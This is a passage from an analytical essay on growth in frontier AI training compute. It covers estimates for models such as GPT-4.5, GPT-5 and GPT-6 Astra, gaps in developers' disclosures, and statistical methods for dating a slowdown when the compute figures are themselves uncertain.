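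With the higher figure for GPT-4.5, the pause ends in February 2025 whether or not xAI is included, because that figure is about four times the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. With the lower figure, GPT-4.5 is 28% above Gemini, a difference much smaller than the error in either estimate. The first substantial increase would then be Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but this is doubtful because Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as its figure for Gemini.

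Epoch's revision of GPT-4.5 therefore matters more here than in a long trend fit, because it means that two companies, not one, had trained models with far more compute than any model from 2023. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra also matters. If that model used 10²⁶ FLOP, as some outsiders think, compute grew very fast in 2023, and GPT-4.5 used only about twice as much 15 months later.

A trend in the largest training runs should include xAI, because its runs took place and its hardware is better documented than its rivals'. But xAI may not be typical of how leading developers used their compute. Andrew Lohn told Transformer that the company had tried to "brute force" a result, since money is easier to come by than better algorithms. Claims about what most leading developers did should therefore not depend on xAI.

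The long-run trend depends much less on xAI. Removing both Grok models from the fit to about 80 top-ten models since 2018 would lower estimated growth from 4.8x to roughly 4.6x a year. Most of the models in that fit came out before Grok-3, so it is weak evidence about growth since then.

### GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had trained each new whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI argued the following month that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

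The argument starts with the reasoning methods that had cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it added very little to total compute because post-training was still a small part of it.

New post-training methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch attributes this to a lack of time. Post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and it needs high-quality training data that takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, but Epoch was unsure how much this mattered,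 since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

OpenAI also had too few chips to spare for a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips for three months, while it also needed them for experiments and for serving users. Transformer's article relies heavily on Epoch's post, which the article's author had helped to copy-edit, so it doesn't independently confirm Epoch's view.

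These are good reasons for OpenAI to have trained a smaller model, but they don't establish how much compute it used. Epoch acknowledged that the exact numbers were uncertain and gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, it could still have used up to about ten times as much as GPT-4 under the higher estimate for GPT-4.5, or up to about three times as much under the lower one.

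The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. Suppose that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a model the size of GPT-4o, and that post-training compute started at 1% of pre-training compute and grew tenfold every four months, the fast rate that Epoch cites. After eight months, total training compute would be 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the higher figure for GPT-4.5. After eleven months, roughly the time from September 2024 to GPT-5's release, it would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly above that figure. Growth in post-training probably slowed before then, and OpenAI must have finished training some time before the release, so Epoch's conclusion is still likely, though "very likely" seems a little too confident.

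Epoch's claim also covers only the final training run. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and thought GPT-5 had probably taken more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is therefore evidence that OpenAI stopped scaling its final runs for a time, but not that it used less compute overall.

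### GPT-6 Astra and other models of 2026

Epoch expected the pause at OpenAI to be temporary. Once post-training used a substantial share of training compute, tripling it would add substantially to the total, and OpenAI would have many more chips. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good text or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent this. For pre-training, You expected no new run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

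OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Russian news report *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ* (72news.ru), citing Axios, says that OpenAI trained it on its largest cluster to date, with more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) also gives 100,000 GPUs and adds a running time of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The cost adds no independent evidence about compute, because multiplying the GPUs by the running time and Infobae's price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour gives nearly the same range, $540 million to $1.0 billion.

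Neither report gives a figure in FLOP, but the hardware formula can provide a rough one. The newer Nvidia chips at the Texas site peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With 30% utilisation and the shorter running time, the total is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and with 50% utilisation and the longer time it is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

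If the reports are right, Astra used about three to six times as much compute as the higher figure for GPT-4.5, and Epoch's prediction was correct. The running time is the most doubtful input, because Infobae gives no source for it.

Even so, Astra would not put the largest runs back on a trend of 5x a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would have reached 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by Astra's release, and growth of 4x a year would have reached 2.6 × 10²⁷. The range above for Astra's compute implies growth of 2.6x to 3.3x a year. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could double Astra's compute, which would raise the top of the growth range to 4x. Doubling the estimate for GPT-4 would lower the growth range to 2.1x to 2.7x.

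This is the best evidence so far that growth in the largest training runs slowed after GPT-4, but it has a serious gap because another company may have trained a larger model than Astra, which is just the 2026 model with the most hardware information. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training seven models, including some with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Outsiders cannot estimate the compute for these models without knowing how many parameters are active and how much text the models process.

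No documented estimate of training FLOP seems to be public for GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra or the leading closed models that Anthropic and Google released in 2026. In late September 2026, weeks after Astra came out, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That record has lasted more than a year mainly because nobody has published estimates for the models that might have broken it.

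Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects OpenAI's next training run to use 400,000 GPUs, according to Infobae. With the same chips and running time as Astra, that run would use about 2–5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Huang gave no date or duration, so the growth rate it would imply is not yet known.

### Missing estimates

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 systems released up to 12 August 2026, using compute figures mainly from Epoch's data. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed system released in 2026.

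Costa wanted to relate compute to task horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% task horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a task horizon, too few to show how one depends on the other.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems partly because they had the records the analysis needed, which affects the percentages. Of the 62 systems, 43 had compute estimates and 26 had task horizons, including seven with both, so every system had at least one of the two. None of the open systems had a task horizon, so all of them had to have a compute estimate. Costa would apparently have left out an open model with neither. The fact that all the open models had compute estimates is therefore partly a result of how Costa built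 the sample, although compute is also much easier to estimate when a developer publishes a model's size and training data.

The lack of compute figures for closed models is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's broader data show a smaller gap in 2023, when 44 of 70 notable base models had known training compute. That sample is not directly comparable with Costa's, but Costa's finding about 2026 fits the absence of figures for models such as GPT-5 and Astra.

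Costa argues that analysts cannot treat these gaps as random, because whether a model has an estimate depends on its developer, its release date and whether its weights are open. Such gaps can look like a slowdown. Suppose the five largest models of one year used 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 units of compute, and the five largest a year later used exactly five times as much.

| | Models with estimates (units of compute) | Largest known model | Geometric mean |
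|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Second year, all known | 80, 40, 20, 10, 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Second year, two largest unknown | 20, 10, 5 | 20 | 10 |

With complete data, the largest known model's compute and the geometric mean both grow 5x per year. If the two largest models of the second year have no estimates, the largest known model's compute grows only 1.25x that year and the geometric mean 2.5x. If the same proportion of models is missing in the third year, measured growth returns to 5x, but from a lower level. A one-time drop in disclosure therefore looks like a temporary pause in growth, while a steady decline in disclosure looks like a lasting slowdown.

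Reporting delays have a similar effect. A model enters the data only after its developer announces it and someone estimates its compute, so the latest year is always the least complete. Epoch found that the number of notable models with compute estimates had fallen slightly since 2021, and in one of its scenarios it attributed the whole decline to these delays.

Medians are even more sensitive to which models are in the data. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a preprint about national competition in AI, calculates that the median training compute of notable models grew 48x from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. It then uses 1.35x as the current annual growth rate. No developer is known to have scaled its training runs this way. The 48x jump suggests that the mix of models changed, and the slowdown afterwards could also reflect a different mix, especially if the largest closed models of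 2025 had no estimates.

Missing estimates could also make a correct forecast look wrong. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, or about 10 in its conservative scenario. The projection covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate. If developers trained 30 models above that threshold, and outsiders could estimate the compute of 8 in every 27, as in Costa's closed sample, only about nine would appear in the data. The count would then resemble the conservative scenario even though the central forecast matched the number of large runs.

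Gaps in the data can also hide a slowdown. If GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, leaving it out removes one of the clearest signs that OpenAI had stopped scaling its final runs, while Grok 4 remains in the data. An analyst who doesn't know the size of the missing models cannot tell which effect is stronger.

### Chips and spending as an upper bound

Developers reveal more about their total computing capacity than about individual training runs. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent number of H100 chips and finds that OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in two years, or about 4x a year.

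A training run cannot use more compute than the developer's chips can supply. The table gives the most compute OpenAI could have used in a 90-day run if it had devoted all its chips to it, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Date | OpenAI's capacity (H100 equivalents) | Maximum compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 103,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| End of 2024 | 386,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
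| End of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |

With its capacity at the end of 2024, OpenAI would have needed every chip for more than five months to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-5 therefore could not realistically have continued the earlier pattern of growth in training compute, regardless of how much OpenAI valued post-training.

But the limit is usually far above the compute used in the actual run, because OpenAI uses most of its chips for other things. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and about half for research and development. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch found that research and development took a larger share in 2024, but that most of it went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

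The share of a company's compute that goes to its largest run can also change. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 200,000 in mid-2024, so the run probably used between a fifth and a half of its capacity. Astra reportedly used 100,000 newer chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. That is about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and probably a smaller share of what it had when it trained Astra. If these figures are right, OpenAI's total compute grew about twice as fast as its largest known cluster for a single run, a difference that an analyst who assumed a constant share would have missed.

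Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI's compute growth of about 4x a year roughly matches the 4–5x trend for the largest training runs, but cautions that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. This matters because the OpenAI series runs to the end of 2025, while the training-run series has few reliable estimates for most of that year.

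Spending constrains estimates of training compute less tightly than chip capacity does. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown 4x a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's has grown 3x a year. This is strong evidence that neither company cut back on compute. But much of the money pays for serving a rapidly growing number of customers. The price of a GPU-hour also rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the same money bought less compute.

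Epoch AI splits Anthropic's 2025 spending into $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on serving models. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $4.1 billion would buy about 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 20 times Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could have used that budget to train a model with ten times the compute of Opus 4, or spent almost all of it on experiments, so the total doesn't show how large its biggest training run was.

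The size of the largest data centre sets a tighter limit on a run at a single site. Epoch AI finds that this size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. If developers kept each run at one site, used the same share of that site and trained for the same length of time, their largest runs could not grow faster than that. But OpenAI has already spread a run over several sites, and developers can also train for longer or use lower-precision arithmetic.

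The existence of a large data centre also doesn't show that anyone has used it for one large training run. Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or at least 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, it could have matched Grok 4's estimated compute in about five weeks, so a much larger run was physically possible by then. The lack of a known one reflects developers' choices, their secrecy, or both.

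Worldwide chip supply grew more slowly after 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, with no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown. The largest training run can still grow 5x a year while supply grows 2.5x, but only if its share of new chips roughly doubles each year. This was still possible at the end of 2025, when OpenAI was using only 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute for all its work.

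## Dating a break when the data points are estimates

An analyst can vary the models' compute estimates within their likely errors, search for a break in each version of the data, and see how often the search finds the same date.

### A simulation of the break date

For each model, the simulation needs the release date, the logarithm of the estimated compute, the standard deviation σ of its error, and a list of the sources and assumptions it shares with other models. Where Epoch AI has recorded an interval for a particular estimate, σ should come from that interval. Otherwise it can come from the confidence class: 0.29 for Confident, 0.61 for Likely and 0.91 for Speculative. The steps are:

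1. Start with every model that might have been among the ten largest at its release, including those that just missed the published list.
2. For each shared source or assumption, draw one error from a normal distribution and add it to the log compute of every model that relies on it. Benchmark reference curves and xAI's statements about its hardware would each get one draw.
3. Draw a separate error for each model and add that too.
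4. Recalculate any estimate that depends on another, such as a fine-tuned model's compute from its base model's.
5. Go through the models in order of release and keep each one that ranks among the ten largest so far.
6. Fit a straight line. Then fit a kink and a discontinuity at every monthly date that leaves at least ten models on each side, and keep the fit with the lowest BIC.
7. If no broken line beats the straight line by at least 2 points, record "no break". Otherwise record the date and the growth rates before and after it.
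8. Go back to step 2 and repeat the process 5,000 times.

The shared draw should replace part of a model's own error, so that the total σ stays the same. If the total σ is 0.29 and the shared part is 0.15, the model's own part is √(0.29² − 0.15²), or about 0.25. The shared error also need not average zero. An analyst who thinks that benchmark imputation overestimates the compute of recent models can centre the shared draw below zero, and lower it further for later release dates.

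The main results are the share of runs with no break and the spread of break dates in the rest. A histogram shows this spread better than an interval, because the dates may cluster around two separate years, and the middle of an interval could then be a date found in hardly any run. The analyst should also report how many breaks were slowdowns and how many were accelerations. With 5,000 runs, random variation in the shares of runs is at most about 1.4 percentage points either way.

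The simulation somewhat exaggerates the scatter because it counts random errors twice. Reselecting the ten largest models shows how much the list can change, but it doesn't remove the bias toward models whose compute was overestimated. The results therefore show how fragile a break is, but they don't correct the estimate of its date.

### A small case by hand

We can compare growth before and after GPT-4 by hand, treating the figures for GPT-3 (3.0 × 10²³ FLOP) and Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP) as exact and only GPT-4's as uncertain. The base-10 logarithms are 23.477 for GPT-3, 25.322 for GPT-4's published figure, and 26.699 for Grok 4.

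Growth was steady if GPT-4 lies on the straight line between the other two models. GPT-4 came out 2.80 years after GPT-3, and Grok 4 came out 2.32 years after GPT-4, so the line's value at GPT-4's release is

23.477 + (2.80 / 5.12) × (26.699 − 23.477) ≈ 25.239

or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-4's true compute was lower than this, growth accelerated. The published figure is higher by 0.083, which with σ = 0.29 is

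0.083 / 0.29 ≈ 0.29 standard deviations

There is about a 39% chance that growth accelerated, even though the central estimates show a slight slowdown, from 4.6x to 3.9x a year. This assumes that the estimate of the slowdown is normally distributed, with a mean 0.29 standard deviations above zero.

Comparing the slopes gives the same result. The slope is 0.659 before GPT-4 and 0.593 after, a difference of 0.066. An error in the logarithm of GPT-4's estimated compute changes that difference by 0.788 (1/2.80 + 1/2.32) times the error. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore 0.29 × 0.788 ≈ 0.229, so the difference is again 0.29 standard deviations (0.066 / 0.229).

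| σ for GPT-4 | Basis | Chance that growth accelerated | Growth after GPT-4 ÷ growth before (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Only utilisation uncertain | 12% | 0.70–1.06 |
| 0.22 | Epoch's interval for GPT-4 | 35% | 0.45–1.7 |
| 0.29 | Confident class | 39% | 0.36–2.0 |
| 0.61 | Likely class | 45% | 0.14–5.3 |

As σ grows, the chance of an acceleration approaches 50%, because the GPT-4 estimate gives less information about whether growth sped up or slowed down. The last column is more useful, and shows that even with σ = 0.29, growth after GPT-4 could have been about a third of the earlier rate or twice as fast.

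The chance of an acceleration depends on the central estimate for GPT-4 as well as the uncertainty around it. If that estimate were 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of Jensen Huang's range, the chance at σ = 0.29 would fall to 21%. With the published figure for GPT-4, giving Grok 4 an independent error of the same size as GPT-4's raises the chance only from 39% to 40%.

If the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 were always wrong by the same factor, the error would cancel out of the growth between them and change only the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this shared error has σ = 0.29 and there are no other errors, the chance of an acceleration is 26%. Shared errors can therefore make a conclusion more or less certain, depending on which models share them.

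### How measurement error affects a fitted break

Statisticians call a fit with a break in it a segmented regression. Most of their work on measurement error in such fits deals with errors on the horizontal axis. Küchenhoff and Carroll (1997), in *Segmented regression with errors in predictors*, found that ignoring these errors biases the estimates, however large the sample. Near the break, horizontal errors put some points on the wrong side of it, so the change in slope looks more gradual and is harder to locate.

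In the compute series, this applies to the gap between release dates and training dates. Random errors in the compute estimates make the break harder to find but don't shift its date in a particular direction. Errors that change over time can create a false break.

*Bayesian analysis of logistic regression with an unknown change point* (Gössl and Küchenhoff, 1999) shows how much correcting for measurement error can shift an estimated threshold. The study used data on 1,256 workers in Munich to find the level of dust above which the risk of chronic bronchitis starts to rise. Without allowing for error in the dust measurements, it put the threshold at 1.27 on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for the error raised the estimate to 1.44 and made it less certain. Two older correction methods, applied to the same data with the same assumed error variance, gave 1.40 and 1.76. The three corrected estimates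 therefore differed by up to 0.36, about twice the 0.17 by which the study's own correction raised the threshold.

### A Bayesian model with measurement error

A Bayesian change-point model treats both the break date and the true compute values as unknowns. A version for training compute could have two equations:

true log compute: yᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + d·max(0, tᵢ − τ) + rᵢ

published estimate: zᵢ = yᵢ + eᵢ + s

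Here rᵢ is the real distance between model i and the trend, eᵢ is the error specific to that model's estimate, and s is an error shared by all estimates from the same source. Before seeing the data, the analyst states how plausible different values of the unknowns are, and the fit then returns a probability for each possible break date. Because the fit separates real scatter from estimation error, it avoids the double counting in the simulation.

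Climate researchers have used both parts of such a model, in separate papers. In *Change points of global temperature*, Cahill (2015) fitted joined line segments to four temperature records and treated every break date as equally likely beforehand. The fits showed breaks at about 1912, 1940 and 1970 but none later. That model has no separate term for measurement error. In *Modeling sea-level change using errors-in-variables integrated Gaussian processes*, Cahill, Kemp and colleagues (2015) gave each sea-level reading its own standard deviation and added a term for unexplained variation. They assumed that the errors were normal and independent, so a version for training compute would have to add the term for shared error.

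Their sea-level model also has no break date, because it lets the rate of change vary continuously. They criticise fitting straight-line segments because it hides gradual change. The same criticism could apply to compute trends, because a slowdown spread over two years would have no single correct date.

The weak point of the Bayesian approach is that the analyst has to supply the size of the errors. Gössl and Küchenhoff assumed that they knew the error variance, because their model could not reliably estimate it from the data. A shared error is even harder to estimate, because it looks the same in the data as a real jump in compute. The scale of s therefore has to come from outside evidence, such as Epoch's tests of benchmark imputation.

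Gössl and Küchenhoff also assumed that a threshold existed, so an analyst applying their method to compute should compare the result with a model that has no break. Pešta (2019) writes in *Changepoint in Linear Relations* that earlier work on data with errors in both variables concentrated on locating a change. Pešta instead begins by testing whether a change occurred, without assuming a particular shape for the error distribution.

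### Multiple imputation

*A Unified Approach to Measurement Error and Missing Data* (Blackwell, Honaker and King, 2015) extends a standard method for filling gaps in data and treats a missing value as an extreme case of measurement error. A value known exactly has an error variance of zero, an estimate has a positive variance, and a missing value has an infinite one.

The method creates several copies of the dataset, usually about five, and replaces every uncertain value in each copy with a random draw. The draw combines the estimate with a prediction from the other data, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The analyst then runs the usual fit on each copy and averages the results. Averaging works better for a growth rate than for a break date, because some copies may have no break. An analyst dating a break would need many more copies and should report the full spread of dates.

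The prediction can affect whether a slowdown appears. GPT-4's estimated compute is six to seven times the value on the trend line for the ten largest models. If models typically lie 0.7 orders of magnitude from that line and the error in GPT-4's estimate has σ = 0.29, the draws for GPT-4 would centre on about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10²⁵. That is below the 1.7 × 10²⁵ at which the slowdown in the three-model case disappears. OpenAI set out to train an unusually large model, so pulling GPT-4's estimate toward the trend line makes little sense. The prediction should therefore also use information about the developer.

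The method assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. It also requires an estimate of the error variance, which can be rough. In one simulation where half the variation in a variable was error, Blackwell and colleagues found that only a very bad guess at the error did worse than ignoring it. If the variance is unknown, they suggest trying a range of plausible values. In a companion article, they tested the method with correlated errors and found that it still worked. But it can correct a bias only if the analyst knows or can estimate its size, so it can't correct an unknown error common to all recent closed models.

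### Whether the fit could detect a slowdown

If a fit finds no recent break, growth may have been steady, or the data may be too noisy to show a change. Cahill checked whether a model could detect the claimed 1998 pause in global warming by adding 100 simulated series with no warming after 1998 to the earlier record. The model found the pause in 92% of them, so its failure to find one in the real record was evidence against a pause.

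The same test for compute would probably be less reassuring. Suppose that 80 models were released at even intervals over 7.5 years and that growth changed when GPT-4 came out. If models typically lie 0.5 orders of magnitude from the trend, the change in slope has a standard error of about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. A fit with a break has two extra parameters, which add 8.8 to its BIC. To offset that penalty, the change in slope must be about three times its standard error, or 0.39. Growth would therefore have to fall from 5x a year to about 2x for the fit to find the break even half the time. With a scatter of 0.7 orders of magnitude, it would have to fall to about 1.4x.

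This rough calculation leaves out errors shared by the estimates. But it suggests that a fall in growth from 5x to 3x a year, which would matter greatly for forecasts, could easily go undetected.

### Models with no estimate

Epoch AI dropped models with no publication date or compute estimate from its comparison of Chinese and other models, as is normal in trend fits. But dropping a model amounts to assuming that it was exactly on trend.

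Multiple imputation would fill the gaps with values based on the models that have estimates. This would work if developers' secrecy were unrelated to how much compute they used, after controlling for the developer, the date and whether the weights are open. Costa argues in the audit that this is unlikely. If developers are more secretive about unusually large runs, the filled-in values will tend to be too low, and if they are more secretive about disappointingly small ones, the values will tend to be too high.

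An analyst can make the assumption about undisclosed training compute explicit by running the whole simulation under three scenarios. In the low scenario, each model whose compute is undisclosed used no more than its predecessor. In the middle scenario, compute kept growing at the developer's earlier rate. In the high scenario, each of these models used the largest share of the developer's chips that seems realistic. The analyst reports the results for each scenario separately because there is little basis for assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

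To change the conclusion, a missing model would need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. The largest model would have reached that level by September 2026 if compute had kept growing at 4.6x a year, as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This amount is at least three times the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra and about three quarters of what all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied in 90 days. An undisclosed run of that size is physically possible, so the evidence for a slowdown among the largest models depends partly on judging such a run unlikely.

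### Simpler checks

Refitting the trend without each model in turn takes little effort and finds individual points that strongly influence the result, but it can miss pairs of influential points. If only AlphaGo Master were removed, AlphaGo Zero would still support the same break, and vice versa. The method is also almost useless for detecting an error shared by many of the compute estimates.

Leaving out all the models whose estimates share a source is a better test. An analyst could drop every benchmark-based estimate, then every estimate that relies on xAI's statements. Cottier and colleagues did something similar for training costs, leaving out models trained on Google's TPU chips because they had to estimate the chips' prices. Cost growth rose from 2.4x to about 2.9x a year. But this cut the sample from 41 models to 22 and removed much of Google's work, so the change may reflect different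 developers as well as uncertain prices. In the compute series, leaving out a source can remove so many recent models that fewer than ten remain after a possible break, too few for the search to find it.

An analyst can also fit the trend only to models whose developers disclosed enough to calculate their compute. This avoids relying on leaks and imputation, but it measures a different trend because it leaves out most of the largest recent models, which are closed. Compute grew 4.6x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only 3.2x a year from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model of 2024 with published compute. Part of this apparently marked slowdown comes from switching from OpenAI's models to Meta's.

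### The disclosures that would help most

For a single model, the most useful pairs of facts are chip-hours and number format, or active parameters and the number of tokens processed. Chip-hours and number format would leave only utilisation uncertain, if the analyst knows the chip and the hours cover only the final run. If the resulting estimate confirmed the published figure for GPT-4, the chance of an acceleration in the three-model case would fall from 39% to 12%. Active parameters and tokens would narrow the estimate further, because the counting formula doesn't need utilisation.

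Even a figure disclosed by the developer might not show whether growth sped up or slowed slightly. If OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rounded to one significant figure, the true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 × 10²⁵, which includes the value expected under steady growth. The announcement would still rule out a large change, because growth after GPT-4 would have to be between 0.75 and 1.12 times the earlier rate.

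Training compute figures for the largest closed models of 2025 and 2026 would help date a break after GPT-4 more than a better figure for GPT-4 would. These models strongly affect the later slope, and most have no estimate. It would also help if a developer disclosed the compute of a model for which Epoch imputed it from benchmarks, because that figure would test the reference curves used for all the other imputed estimates.

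Even developers of open models rarely report compute fully. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked the documents for 41 releases against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard. All 41 were either open-weight or more fully open, with training code and data also released.

| Disclosure criterion | Open weights only (27) | More fully open (14) | All (41) |
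|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the final run, with method | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Running time and chip-hours | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 | 37 |

For trend fitting, disclosure is better than the first row suggests. Islam and Zaman gave Llama 3.1 no credit for compute because Meta did not explain how it had measured or estimated its stated figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders can also count the parameters of open-weight models, so they can at least roughly calculate training compute for the 37 releases that give the size of their training data. But the data-size criterion doesn't cover how many times the developer trained on the same text, and none of the 24 criteria covers the number format.

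Disclosure is not improving steadily. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the later release lost credit on a compute criterion ten times and gained it six times. The sample is not representative, and an AI model drafted the scores, though both authors checked them. The study covers no closed models, so it cannot show how much their developers disclose.
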